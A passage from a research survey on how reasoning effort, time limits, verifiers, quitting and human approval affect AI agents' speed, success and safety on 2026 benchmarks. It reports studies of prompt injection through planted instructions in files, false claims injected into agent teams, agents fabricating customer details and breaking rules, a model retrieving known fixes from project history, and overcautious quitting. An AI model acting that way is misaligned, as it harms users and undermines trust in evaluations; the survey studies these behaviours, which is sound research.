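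OSWorld waits a fixed two seconds after each action. *cua-speedrun* identified this wait as a major source of delay. It also makes measured times hard to interpret, because it can be longer than necessary after a quick action and too short after a slow one. *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch* (2026) separates useful waiting from waste by recording the screen ten times a second. It classifies waiting as idle if the screen has already stopped changing. A screenshot is premature if the agent takes it before the screen settles, and stale if the screen changes before the agent acts on it.

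### When the verdict is wrong

All of these scores depend on the benchmark detecting success correctly. Dong, Ma and colleagues examined 150 runs that five web and desktop benchmarks had marked as failures (*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, July 2026). They concluded that 15.3% of those verdicts were wrong. In 16 runs, the agent had done the task but the automatic checker rejected the result. In 7 others, the task was impossible. One OSWorld task, for example, involved the battery percentage of a virtual machine that had no battery data.

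The true error rate is hard to judge and could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 22%. On the 104 runs that two language models and two groups of people all reviewed, their estimates ranged from 8% to 20%. Dong and colleagues examined only failures, so they can't say how often benchmarks pass an agent that should have failed.

Impossible tasks in a benchmark can make the benefit of working slowly look much smaller than it is. If 3 of every 100 tasks are impossible, agent C in the earlier example fails only 2 solvable tasks, while A fails 37. A's failure rate is then about 18 times C's on solvable tasks, compared with 8 times C's on all tasks.

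Dong and colleagues judged 122 of the failures to be genuine. The most common kind, at 29.5%, was repeating an action that had no effect. One agent clicked "ALL RESULTS" 27 times while the screen stayed the same. Checking whether the first click had worked might have helped that agent, but more time wouldn't have.

### Proposals for measuring speed directly

Dong and colleagues want benchmarks to show whether an agent acted in time and what its success cost. Their first proposal, critical-window slack, is for things that disappear, such as a link with a countdown. Suppose the link stays available for *R* opportunities to observe and act, and the agent clicks it on opportunity *r*. Then

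slack = (*R* − *r* + 1) / *R*,

or zero if the agent misses it. For a link that lasts 10 opportunities, clicking on the third gives 0.8 and clicking on the last gives 0.1.

Because the benchmark controls these opportunities, slack doesn't depend on hardware, but it also doesn't show whether a real link would have expired before a slow model responded. Dong and colleagues therefore also propose reporting how often agents miss real deadlines, along with success-versus-deadline curves, which plot the success rate at each time limit on stated hardware. Curves for the three agents above would show A ahead at short deadlines, B at medium ones and C at long ones, so readers could choose an agent based on their own deadlines.

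Some benchmarks already report success at different time limits. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* plots the share of tasks solved by each minute of its three-hour runs. *TML-Bench* (2026) runs data-science tasks with limits of 240, 600 and 1,200 seconds, and counts a late run as a timeout even if the agent has produced a submission. A separate run for each limit is more expensive, but it is more realistic if agents know the limit, because an agent with four minutes may plan differently from one with three hours.

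The last proposal is dollar cost per verified success, which is the total spent on the model, tools, test environment and checking, divided by the number of successes. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol both have a 58.2% success rate on the Terminal-Bench 4.0 leaderboard, but Snorkel AI gives the cost of the whole evaluation as $3,300 for Astra and $600 for Sol. Each success therefore cost more than five times as much with Astra as with Sol.

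Cost per success has the same weakness as throughput, because it counts only what the agent spent on a failure. If a minute of each agent's time costs a dollar, A is the cheapest at $1.67 per success, followed by B at $3.75 and C at $10.53. These figures leave out the damage from A's failures. Dong and colleagues ran no new agents, so they haven't shown how well any of these measures works in practice.

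### Reliability has improved less than accuracy

Even an accurate success rate doesn't show whether an agent will succeed again on the same task. Rabanser and colleagues use twelve metrics to measure their four parts of reliability, described earlier. For consistency, they compare the outcomes of repeated runs, the kinds of actions the agent takes, the order of those actions and the resources it uses. For robustness, they test whether the agent still succeeds when there are technical faults, changes in data formats or rewordings of the instruction. Three predictability metrics compare the agent's stated confidence with its results, and two safety metrics measure how often it breaks rules and how much harm that does.

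The study first appeared in February 2026, and a later version corrects an error in how it calculated outcome consistency. It now covers 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Each model made five attempts at each of GAIA's 165 research and file-handling tasks and each of 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench.

Accuracy rose steadily over those two years, while overall reliability improved only a little. Reliability improved moderately in customer service and barely on GAIA's more open-ended tasks. Agents often failed at tasks they had solved on another attempt, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Newer models improved more at judging their overall chance of success and at following rules, although incorrect charges and refunds were still the most common violation.

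Two benchmarks with one harness each are a narrow basis for conclusions about agents in general. Outcome consistency is also useful only alongside the success rate. For a task with success rate *p*, it is (2*p* − 1)², which is 1 whether the agent always succeeds or always fails. An agent that improves from never solving a task to solving it half the time falls from 1 to 0, although most users would prefer the improved agent.

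Rabanser and colleagues found that agents use very different amounts of computing and text from one run of a task to the next, especially on GAIA. To measure this, they divide the standard deviation of each resource, such as time, cost or number of calls, by its mean, then average the results and take exp(−average) as the score. An agent whose standard deviation is half the mean for every resource scores about 0.61. The project's website, *Key Findings*, describes agents as allocating effort "unpredictably".

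Uneven effort makes an agent's bill and running time hard to predict, but it isn't always a fault. An agent that follows Wald's method stops early when the evidence is clear and continues when it isn't, so its effort can vary even between runs of the same task. The metric can't distinguish this from variation that serves no purpose. It also doesn't reward speed, since an agent that always takes exactly an hour gets a perfect score for time.

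### Completed tasks with unsafe steps

An agent can finish a task and still do something harmful. In *AGENTS4D*, Zhou, Ke and colleagues (2026) tested how often this happens when someone tries to mislead the agent. They made 328 cases from 76 office tasks by planting harmful instructions in a file, webpage, tool or other source. For example, a document might tell the agent to send private data elsewhere. They ran every case once with each of 20 combinations of harness and model, for 6,560 runs in total.

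The agent did something unsafe, or attempted to, in 4,461 runs, and it still completed the task in 97% of them. The overall completion rate was 93.7%, but the safe success rate was about 27.5%. The combination with the highest completion rate, 98.5%, had a safe success rate of about 10%.

These results show that a completion score can miss most violations. If an agent saves time by not checking where an instruction came from, a benchmark that scores only the finished document may rate it as faster and equally good. Zhou and colleagues planted a risk in every case, so these aren't everyday rates. They also didn't vary the agents' speed, so the results don't show that hurrying made the agents less safe.

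### Why simple success scores remain useful

The main argument for a simple success score is that it is easier to compare across laboratories and over time. Task times depend on the provider's servers and the test machine as well as the agent. *cua-speedrun* warns that its times and costs reflect conditions on the day of testing, since providers can change speeds and prices later. A model can therefore move up a speed ranking even if it hasn't changed.

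Users also differ in how much they value time. A score that combines success and speed has to give time the same weight for everyone, and that weight may suit neither a person waiting at a screen nor a company running agents overnight. Even Dong and colleagues say that success rate "remains the right top-line metric", with time and cost reported beside it.

A success rate is independent of hardware only if agents rarely run out of time. When time limits are tight, faster servers can raise the score as well as shorten task times. Terminal-Bench now requires new runs whenever it changes the time, memory or processing power that agents have, because old scores are no longer comparable. Loose limits avoid most of this problem, but developers can then raise their scores with effort settings so slow that few users would wait for them. Publishing success rates and task times at several effort settings,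 with the hardware and date, would let readers weigh speed against success for themselves.

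## Experiments on reasoning effort in coding and computer-use agents

To test whether a slower setting makes an agent more reliable, researchers have to vary that setting while keeping the model, harness and tasks the same. Several groups did this in 2026, some with desktop agents and others with coding agents. Most ran each task once per setting, so small differences between settings may be due to chance.

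### Desktop agents on identical machines

Desktop agents were extremely slow in the timings that Abhyankar and colleagues first published in June 2025. One took 12 minutes to double-space two paragraphs, which a person with basic computer skills can do in under 30 seconds. Another took more than 40 minutes to create a user account with access to a single folder. The most successful agent they examined solved 41.4% of OSWorld's tasks.

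By September 2026, the best agents averaged about 90 seconds per OSWorld task and scored around 90%. Those figures come from *cua-speedrun*, a Carnegie Mellon University study that tested 56 configurations on OSWorld and 21 on the harder OSWorld 2.0. Each configuration combined a model, a harness and a level of reasoning effort. Every run used the same kind of virtual machine at the same cloud provider. Each run was timed from when the agent received its instruction until it finished or reached a limit, which excluded starting the machine and checking the result.

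The team used 50 tasks from OSWorld and 52 from OSWorld 2.0, selected to give roughly the same scores as the full sets. On OSWorld, the estimate for a model not used in the selection was off by about 2 percentage points on average. One task is also worth 2 points, so a 2-point gap between two agents is weak evidence that one is better. Scores include partial credit.

They also checked that the machines carried out the models' commands correctly. One common method of sending keystrokes typed ">" instead of "<", and one harness scrolled up instead of down. Errors like these make an agent fail or repeat itself regardless of how well it reasons. After repairs, all 94 test actions worked in all five trials.

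### Small gains on easy tasks, larger ones on hard tasks

The table shows scores and average task times for three models.

| Model and effort | OSWorld | OSWorld 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, low | 90.8% in 90 s | 68.2% in 904 s |
| GPT-6 Astra, medium | 89.6% in 90 s | 67.2% in 828 s |
| GPT-6 Astra, high | 89.6% in 101 s | 75.0% in 914 s |
| GPT-6 Astra, extra high | 91.6% in 127 s | 76.9% in 1,237 s |
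| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low | 91.6% in 127 s | 35.3% in 1,387 s |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, medium | 91.6% in 250 s | 59.9% in 2,052 s |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high | 87.6% in 348 s | 60.2% in 3,059 s |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview, low | 33.6% in 492 s | not tested |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview, medium | 57.6% in 268 s | not tested |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview, high | 59.6% in 337 s | not tested |

On OSWorld, the highest-scoring settings on the Pareto frontier are, from fastest to slowest, Claude Opus 5 on low effort (87.6% in 86 seconds), Astra on low and Astra on extra high. Moving Astra from low to extra high adds 37 seconds and 0.8 points, but the gain is doubtful because four of the five runs on low scored 91.6%, the same as the single run on extra high.

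On OSWorld 2.0, Astra makes up the entire frontier, and effort matters more. Raising effort from medium to high adds 7.8 points and 86 seconds. Going from high to extra high adds another 323 seconds but only 1.9 points, the equivalent of one task. If we treat the scores as success rates and apply the earlier break-even calculation for fast and slow agents, high effort saves time over medium when a failure takes more than about 18 minutes to fix, and extra high saves time over high only when a failure takes more than about 4.7 hours.

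Some agents took longer than others without scoring higher. On OSWorld, Kimi K3 at maximum reasoning effort got the same score as Astra at high effort but took 4.4 times as long. The fastest high-scoring agents were fast mainly because they generated less text. Claude Sonnet 5 at high effort matched Astra's score at medium effort, but it generated 3.5 times as much text and took 141 seconds, compared with 90 for Astra.

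### When more reasoning saves time

Gemini 3 Flash Preview, an older model, became faster and more successful when it reasoned more. Moving from low to medium effort raised its score by 24 points and cut its average task time from 492 seconds to 268.

The explanation is that on medium effort the agent stopped repeating actions that didn't work. On low effort, for example, it kept trying to enter text in a spreadsheet through key combinations instead of typing it. It averaged 56 model calls per task on low and about 33 on medium. Each call, including the wait for the screen, took 8 to 9 seconds at either setting. The extra thinking came to only about 100 tokens per call, so it took little time compared with another step. Model fees on medium were also less than half those on low.

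The benefit ran out quickly. High effort added only 2 points over medium and took 69 seconds longer.

In some newer models, the time saved on steps nearly offsets the extra time spent thinking at higher reasoning effort. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.8% in 100 seconds per task at low effort and 81.6% in 108 seconds at extra high. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 75.8% in 129 seconds at low effort and 89.6% in 141 seconds at high.

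### When faster screens waste time

A typical test set-up takes 2.5 to 3.5 seconds to carry out an action and return a screenshot, mostly because of the fixed two-second pause described earlier. The Carnegie Mellon team built a version that takes less than 30 milliseconds and ran Astra on low effort five times with each set-up.

With the faster version, screen processing time fell from 12.7 seconds per task to 0.3, but total task time rose from 89.5 seconds to 99.0. All five runs with the faster version took longer than any of the five with the standard one. The average score hardly changed.

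The agent was now seeing windows before they had updated. In one run, it opened a "Save As" window but received a screenshot without it. It requested another screenshot, which arrived 5.8 seconds later and showed the window. A wait of about a tenth of a second would have been enough, but the model hadn't learned to judge such short waits. Over a whole task, the agent saved about 12 seconds of screen processing but lost 18 seconds to extra model calls and related work, plus nearly 4 seconds to waits it requested.

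*Don't Sleep, Keep Watch* (November 2026) tests a way to avoid both problems. Its system, NightWatch, adds a small vision model that continuously monitors the screen and answers fixed questions, such as whether a page is still loading or a button is still there. Simple rules use the answers to wake the agent when the screen is ready, cancel its reasoning if a new window has made it obsolete, and block a click if its target has moved. The agent's own model and prompt stay the same.

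On 100 OSWorld tasks, each run three times, NightWatch cut the time spent outside the model's reasoning by a third, from 197 seconds per task to 133. Total task time fell by only 8%, from 666 seconds to 615, because the model's calls took up most of it. The success rate was 68.0% with NightWatch and 66.3% without, a difference smaller than the variation between runs. With a second, smaller model, total time fell by 11%.

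Nearly all of this gain came from ending waits at the right moment. A simpler version that waited for the pixels to stop changing took 771 seconds per task, compared with 612 for NightWatch in a matching run. A page can briefly stop changing while it loads, so the researchers trained the watcher on recordings that showed what each screen did next. NightWatch can't help when the screen changes faster than the model can produce an action, a problem that also affects robots when their surroundings are moving.

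### Fewer screenshots and different harnesses

Agents can also save time by taking several actions between screenshots, as Abhyankar and colleagues proposed. Astra already does this. When the Carnegie Mellon team made it take a new screenshot after every action, its OSWorld score stayed at 91.6%, but its average task time at extra high effort rose from 127 seconds to 183. In one spreadsheet task, Astra cleaned up a column of film titles in all five runs at low effort. In the slowest run, it entered formulas row by row and took 97 seconds, while in the fastest it filled the whole column at once and took 40.

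Batching, or allowing several tool calls at once, didn't always help. For Kimi K3 on maximum effort, it cut task time from 606 seconds to 444 and raised the score by 4 points. On high effort, it increased task time by 53 seconds and lowered the score by 2 points. Each setting was run only once on 50 tasks, so the differences in score could be due to chance.

The harness can matter as much as the effort setting. The team ran GPT-5.6 Luna, a small model, through OpenAI's Codex harness and through a simple program that called the model directly. On low effort, Codex scored 75.6%, compared with 61.8% for the simple program, but took almost twice as long (145 seconds, up from 74). On medium and high effort, the simple program was both faster and more successful, so the choice of harness involved a tradeoff between speed and success only on low effort.

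These results have limits beyond the small number of tasks. The team repeated only Astra's low setting, so the variation between runs is unknown for most of the other configurations. OSWorld is also nearly saturated for the best agents, which leaves little room for extra reasoning to help. The scores also don't show whether faster agents did more damage while working on the tasks.

### Codex-Spark and the full model

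OpenAI released Codex-Spark in February 2026 as a smaller version of its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex‑Spark* (2026), the smaller model generates more than 1,000 tokens per second on specialised chips. It also makes small, targeted edits by default and doesn't run tests unless the user asks.

OpenAI published its comparison of Spark with the full model as charts, and The Decoder's *OpenAI has yet another new coding model* gives the numbers. On SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of repairs and additions to real software projects, the two models reached similar accuracy, but Spark took 2 to 3 minutes and the full model took 15 to 17. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, Spark scored 58.4% and the full model 77.3%.

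The tradeoff was therefore large on one benchmark and small or absent on the other. Since the model, the hardware and the working style all changed together, the figures don't show which caused the lower score. The times are also estimates, which OpenAI calculated by adding up text generation, prompt processing, tool use and network delays. The figures are ten months old, and OpenAI has since released much stronger models.

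Faster generation didn't speed up the whole task by the same amount. OpenAI's *Speeding up agentic workflows with WebSockets* gives a speed of about 65 tokens per second for the company's earlier flagship models. Spark generated text at about 15 times that speed, but finished SWE-Bench Pro tasks only about 6 times as fast as the full model. At that generation speed, delays in OpenAI's own servers became a bottleneck, and the company had to reduce those too.

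Soon after the release, Goedecke's *Two different tricks for fast LLM inference* contrasted Spark with Anthropic's fast mode, which served the full Claude Opus 4.6 up to 2.5 times as fast for six times the price. Goedecke found that Spark got confused and made tool-call errors that the full model would not have made. Goedecke argues that a much faster agent that makes 20% more mistakes is a bad tradeoff, because users spend most of their time dealing with mistakes.

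This is one developer's impression, and the benchmark figures only partly support it. If accuracy is equal, as it roughly was on SWE-Bench Pro, the faster model is better however long a failure takes to repair. On Terminal-Bench, Spark failed on about 19 more tasks in every 100 than the full model. If Spark also saved about 13 minutes per task on that benchmark, the full model would be better when a failure takes more than about 70 minutes to repair. Many coding mistakes take less time to fix, but a mistake that reaches customers could take far more.

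### The same coding model at different effort settings

In *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) report the most detailed comparison for coding. They ran eight models on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1 and on 44 SWE-Bench Pro tasks, changing only the reasoning effort. The effect of effort depended on the benchmark, as GPT-5.6 Sol's success rates show.

| GPT-5.6 Sol | Low | Medium | High | Extra high |
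|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 76.4% | 76.4% | 85.4% | 82.0% |
| SWE-Bench Pro, original | 61.4% | 72.7% | 72.7% | 77.3% |
| SWE-Bench Pro, corrected | 59.1% | 56.8% | 61.4% | 59.1% |

GPT-5.6 Sol had the same success rate at low and extra high reasoning effort on a corrected version of SWE-Bench Pro, for which Sun and colleagues removed each project's history and blocked most internet access. On the original benchmark, extra effort had seemed to help a great deal, mostly because the model looked up the correct repair more often, which the project's history could include. It did so on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at extra high. OpenAI published its SWE-Bench Pro figures for Codex-Spark before this correction, so they may have the same problem.

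Other models still improved on the corrected tasks. Kimi K3 went from 54.5% on low to 70.5% on its maximum setting, and DeepSeek V4 Flash from 54.5% to 72.7%. On Terminal-Bench, GPT-5.6 Luna rose steadily from 49.4% on low to 70.8% on extra high. The smaller Luna gained much more from reasoning than Sol, which already solved most tasks on low.

Agents also failed some tasks at higher effort that they had solved at lower effort. When GPT-5.6 Sol's effort was raised from high to extra high on Terminal-Bench, it solved five tasks it had previously failed and failed eight it had previously solved. Each task ran only once per setting, so this doesn't show that too much reasoning causes failures. In a separate check with four runs per setting, such failures were about as common as chance would predict. The scoring also put high effort at a disadvantage, because Terminal-Bench has time limits and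 any SWE-Bench Pro run that cost more than $5 counted as a failure.

Turning reasoning off can make an agent slower, for the same reason as with Gemini 3 Flash Preview. On tasks that GPT-5.6 Luna solved at every setting, it made an average of 21.5 model calls with reasoning off and 5.4 with reasoning on low. Running it with reasoning off cost 4.6 times as much, because the model had to process a growing history again at every call.

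*PersonaCodeBench* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) adds a simulated user who reveals requirements during the session, such as an explanation for a student or a solution that needs no new software. A run succeeds only if the code works and meets all of these requirements within a set budget. On 100 tasks, GPT-6 Astra's success rate rose from 38% on medium effort to 48% on maximum, and GPT-6.1 Sol's rose from 31% on medium to 42% on extra high. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 40% on medium and 39% on high.

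The totals combine two opposite trends. Between medium and extra high effort, GPT-6.1 Sol's score rose from 14.3% to 57.1% on the 28 tasks from one source but fell from 52.6% to 31.6% on the 19 tasks from another. The fall amounts to only four tasks, so it could easily be chance, but the rise is too large to dismiss.

Extra reasoning may also help agents less than being able to test their ideas. *SWE-Test* (2026) measures whether agents can find security flaws by predicting an input that triggers them. It reports that when GLM-5.1 got feedback on its attempts, its success rate rose from 25.0% at low reasoning effort to 38.3% at high effort. Without feedback, the rates were 6.7% and 18.3%, so the model did better at low effort with feedback than at high effort without it.

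### More time for the same coding agent

Unlike reasoning effort, a time limit may stop an agent without changing how it works. *Executable but Unfaithful* (2026) gave three coding agents between 60 and 600 seconds to write software tests. At 60 seconds, they averaged 10.5% in Java and 5.5% in Python on a measure of whether the tests ran successfully. The agents often ran out of time before they could write, run and repair a test. Longer limits raised the scores substantially.

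But a test that runs may not check the intended behavior. In Python, the agents' scores for matching that behavior were slightly lower with a 600-second limit than with a 300-second limit. Some agents also stopped well before the limit, so they did less than twice as much work when given twice the time.

A time limit can affect an agent's score even when the agent never reaches it. *OWE-Bench* (2026) tests agents on long engineering problems, including aircraft design. With a four-hour limit, Claude Opus often stopped work on the aircraft after about an hour. *OWE-Bench* reports that halving the usual limit lowered Claude Opus's score by 11 points across five tasks, although no run used all its time. On the aircraft task, doubling the limit from 8 to 16 hours raised its score by 10.8 points, with a plausible range of 2.1 to 19.3. GLM-5.3, by contrast, worked just as long and scored the same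 on that task with either limit.

Models also differ in how soon extra time stops helping. *ScienceIDE* (2026) tracked success on scientific programming tasks over one-hour runs. After ten minutes, GPT-6 Astra had solved 49.6% of the tasks and Claude Fable 25.9%. Fable overtook Astra at about 31 minutes. Astra gained 2.0 points between 20 and 60 minutes, compared with 11.8 for Fable and 30.2 for Qwen3.8 Max. All the agents had the full hour, so results might differ in runs limited to ten minutes.

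### Why the best setting depends on the task

Extra reasoning helps most when a task is difficult for the model but within its reach, which fits Bogacz and colleagues' theory of simple choices. Gemini 3.8 Flash gained nothing from extra effort on OSWorld but about 25 points on OSWorld 2.0. Muse Spark 1.3, a weaker model, showed the opposite pattern in *cua-speedrun*. Going from minimal to extra high effort raised its OSWorld score from 61.6% to 77.6%, but its OSWorld 2.0 score stayed between 31% and 34% at every setting while its task time rose by about half. Extra effort can still help a model with a low score. On OSWorld 2.0, Kimi K3 improved from 19.2% on low effort to 28.5% on maximum, though its time per task rose from 31 to 80 minutes.

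On tasks a model can already do, high effort mostly adds time. The Carnegie Mellon team compared settings on the 13 OSWorld 2.0 tasks that Astra completed at every level of effort. Astra took an average of 792 seconds per task on low, 753 on medium, 817 on high and 1,132 on extra high. Gemini 3.8 Flash completed five tasks at every level, and took more than twice as long on high as on low.

In coding, too, Claude Opus 5 got the same score at all five effort levels on two software-building tasks described in *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026). On one, high effort took more than three times as long as low effort. On the other, the agent seemed to fail the same two checks at every level, which led the researchers to discover that the checks were faulty.

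A user could save a lot of time by matching effort to difficulty, but models aren't yet good at doing this in advance. When Sun and colleagues asked models to choose an effort level from the task description, the results were not consistently better than choosing at random. Models did better when they started on the lowest setting and tried again on the highest only if the first attempt failed a correctness check. On Terminal-Bench, this raised GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate from 83.0% with the highest setting alone to 88.6%, and lowered model fees by 17%.

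The saving was 26% when Sun and colleagues also counted the user's waiting time at the average US wage of $33.54 an hour. That estimate assumes the user does nothing else while the model generates text and leaves out time spent on tools. For four of the eight models, the method raised Terminal-Bench fees because too many tasks needed a second attempt.

Some of the improvement in success comes from having two attempts. The comparison used the benchmark's own verifier to decide when to retry, and most users have no check that accurate. A weaker check would miss some failures and send some correct work back for a slow second attempt. Like any method that relies on retries, this one is also unsuitable where failures can't be undone.

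## Experiments on added checks, pauses and quitting

Raising reasoning effort adds time throughout a task. Developers can instead add time at particular points by having a program check each action before it runs or by asking a person to confirm it. They can also tell the agent to stop when it is unsure.

### Checking every action

*The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) compares three agent designs on airline and retail customer-service tasks from τ-bench. In the simplest, the model chooses an action and the harness carries it out. In the second, Triad, the same model makes a plan, proposes an action and then checks the proposal for general mistakes. The third, Triad-Safety, adds the company's rules to the checking prompt, such as confirming a customer's identity before changing a booking. When the check rejects an action, the agent sees the reason and can revise it. After three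 rejections in one turn, the harness carries out the latest version anyway.

The table shows the share of tasks completed, with the share completed without breaking a rule in brackets.

| Model and tasks | No checks | Triad | Triad-Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% (0.0%) | 25.3% (0.7%) | 23.3% (0.0%) |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% (0.0%) | 20.0% (0.0%) | 21.5% (0.6%) |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% (0.7%) | 26.0% (5.3%) | 25.3% (4.7%) |
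| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% (2.6%) | 5.5% (4.4%) | 5.5% (2.9%) |

Planning and checking hardly changed the success rate, and they raised the safe success rate by less than 5 points at best. Adding the company's rules to the check brought no further gain. The agents made 1.6 to 2.2 times as many model calls and used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens, an overhead that Sah and colleagues call the verifier tax. They didn't report task times, but the calls run one after another, so the time spent on them probably about doubled.

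Checks slowed the agents mainly at the start. On airline tasks, GPT-OSS-20B without checks had completed 16.0% of tasks after 5 turns and 22.7% after 10, and it completed no more after that. With Triad-Safety's checks, it had completed 9.3% after 5 turns, 20.7% after 10 and 23.3% by the end. GLM-4-9B needed more turns, completing 14.7% after 10 and 28.7% after 30 without checks, compared with 14.0% and 25.3% with Triad-Safety. In a separate test on retail tasks, raising GPT-OSS-20B's limit from 15 turns to 30 increased its success rate from 3.2% to 5.2%. Higher limits, up to 80 turns, brought no further improvement, and safe success stayed near zero at every limit.

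Agents rarely found a safe way to finish the task after an unsafe action was blocked. After nearly 85% of interventions, the agent repeated itself or stalled until it ran out of turns. In the few runs with three rejections in a row, the reason was the same each time, so further retries wouldn't have helped. The method sometimes worked as intended. One agent tried to change a customer's flights without checking who the customer was. After the rejection, it asked for a passport number or an email address and postcode, then completed the task properly.

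The checks also missed a common violation. Sah and colleagues found made-up information in 93.7% of GPT-OSS-20B's retail runs. In one, a customer didn't want to share personal details, so the agent looked up "John Doe" at postcode 12345, and the test system accepted it. A model that reads the proposed action can't easily tell whether the customer gave a name or the agent made it up. This may explain why nearly every retail run still broke a rule even though the check, by the researchers' count, stopped 94.1% of rule-breaking proposals.

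Sah and colleagues mostly blame the agents' inability to recover, but some of their evidence for this is thin. GPT-OSS-20B succeeded after 8 of 25 safety rejections in airline tasks and after none of 3 in retail. Both models are small by current standards, and each checked its own work. A stronger agent with a separate checker might do much better.

### What each level of checking buys

*From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found checks far more effective in teams of agents that pass messages to one another. The researchers inserted one false claim into each task, either stated plainly or disguised as company policy or an urgent security fix. Their checker splits every message into single claims and compares them with claims it has already confirmed. It blocks any claim that contradicts a confirmed one and sends it back for rewriting.

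The checker has three modes for handling claims that it can neither confirm nor reject using earlier claims. Speed mode passes these claims on with a warning, Balanced mode verifies those from agents that many others rely on, and Strict mode verifies them all. The baseline is self-reflection, in which each agent reviews its own message before sending it.

| Mode | Safe completion | Time per safe completion | Added time per added safe completion |
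|---|---|---|---|
| Self-reflection | 32% | 92 s | – |
| Speed | 88% | 150 s | 1.7 min |
| Balanced | 91% | 180 s | 17 min |
| Strict | 93% | 218 s | 32 min |

The last column gives the break-even, calculated as for the fast and slow agents earlier by dividing the added time by the added share of safe completions. Speed is worth the added time over self-reflection if a failure loses more than about 2 minutes, while Strict is worth it over Balanced only if a failure loses more than half an hour. These figures are rough because the times leave out failed runs. The comparison between Strict and Balanced is also sensitive to rounding, since averaging the detailed results gives a gain of only 1.4 points, which would raise the break-even to about 45 minutes.

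The first step helped so much because self-reflection almost never caught disguised claims. Against plainly inserted claims, safe completion was already 83% with self-reflection and rose to 95% with Speed. Nearly all the net gain from Speed to Balanced came from one combination, in which a system that routes its work through a central agent received a false claim disguised as policy. In that case, safe completion rose from 58.3% to 85.8% when the checker verified the central agent's claims, and it was 85.0% under Strict, which verified every agent's claims.

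Xie and colleagues also tested two quicker checkers from other researchers. Both kept the false claim out of the final result in more than three-quarters of runs, but they completed only 11% and 16% of tasks safely because they often left the team with nothing usable. In another test, the researchers let their own checker detect false claims but not block them. It kept the false claim out of the result in 3.1% of runs, only slightly more than the 2.2% with no checker, and runs took twice as long.

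### Letting the agent quit

An agent that quits stops spending time on the task but leaves the work to the user. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the option to quit makes agents safer. It used ToolEmu, a benchmark in which a language model simulates the tools, including bank accounts, medical records and smart locks. Each of the 144 scenarios gives the agent a harmless but incomplete instruction that could cause harm if the agent guesses wrong. For example, a user asks the agent to give Alice Smith access for a delivery, and the agent can't be sure which person that is. Another model scored each run from 0 to 3 for safety and for helpfulness.

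The researchers gave 12 models three versions of the prompt. The first didn't mention quitting. The second told the agent it could quit "at any time if you want to". The third made quitting a responsibility and listed when the agent must quit, such as when it "cannot rule out negative consequences for any of the possible actions" or needs more information to act safely. The agent quit by explaining its concerns in a final answer.

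Only offering the option to quit raised safety by an average of 0.17 points. The detailed instruction raised it by 0.40 and lowered helpfulness by 0.03. Claude 4 Sonnet changed the most. It quit in 72% of scenarios, and its safety score rose from 1.01 to 2.22 with almost no loss of helpfulness. GPT-4o also became much safer, but its helpfulness fell from 1.16 to 0.85. Llama 3.1 8B never quit under the detailed instruction, and its safety score fell slightly. GPT-5, initially the safest model, quit in only 12% of scenarios, but its safety score still rose by 0.33 points.

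The small drop in helpfulness probably depends on the scenarios, which all contained a danger. Most models scored only about 1 out of 3 for helpfulness before they had the option to quit, so their scores could not fall far. Bonagiri and colleagues didn't measure how often the same instruction would make an agent abandon ordinary, safe tasks, and an agent that quit 72% of those would be useless.

### How carefully people approve actions

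Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reports that users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports 97%. Most of the commands were probably harmless, so these figures alone don't prove that people approve without reading. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code showed them, which suggests that they read when there is something substantial to judge.

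Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers is stronger evidence. Partway through a coding session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, while the automatic check in auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, a decline known as approval fatigue. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had nothing at risk, so they may have been less careful than real users. Anthropic also published the results to explain why it was making auto mode the default.

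*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the user approved a prompt that didn't show what the command would do. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever the script contains. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep the work going rather than growing trust.

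### What careful approval costs

Better prompts help people catch more unsafe requests, but they take longer to read. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), 80 volunteers made 960 decisions using four kinds of prompt. The unsafe requests often looked harmless on their own. In one, the user had told the agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copied the raw invoices into a file, then asked to send that file to the auditor, whom the user had approved.

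With a short description of the next action, volunteers approved 55.0% of unsafe requests and took a median of 16 seconds. With a full log of earlier steps, they approved 32.5% and took 39 seconds. With a summary of what the action would do given those steps, they approved 24.2% and took 33 seconds, although the difference between the summary and the log could be due to chance. Approvals of legitimate requests fell from 91.7% with the short description to 85.8% with the summary.

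The summary therefore took 17 seconds longer to read than the short description and prevented 31 unsafe approvals per 100 unsafe requests. Half the requests in the study were unsafe, but the share is presumably far smaller in everyday use. If it were 1 in 100, then for each unsafe action they stopped, people would spend about an hour and a half more on reading and wrongly refuse about 19 more legitimate requests.

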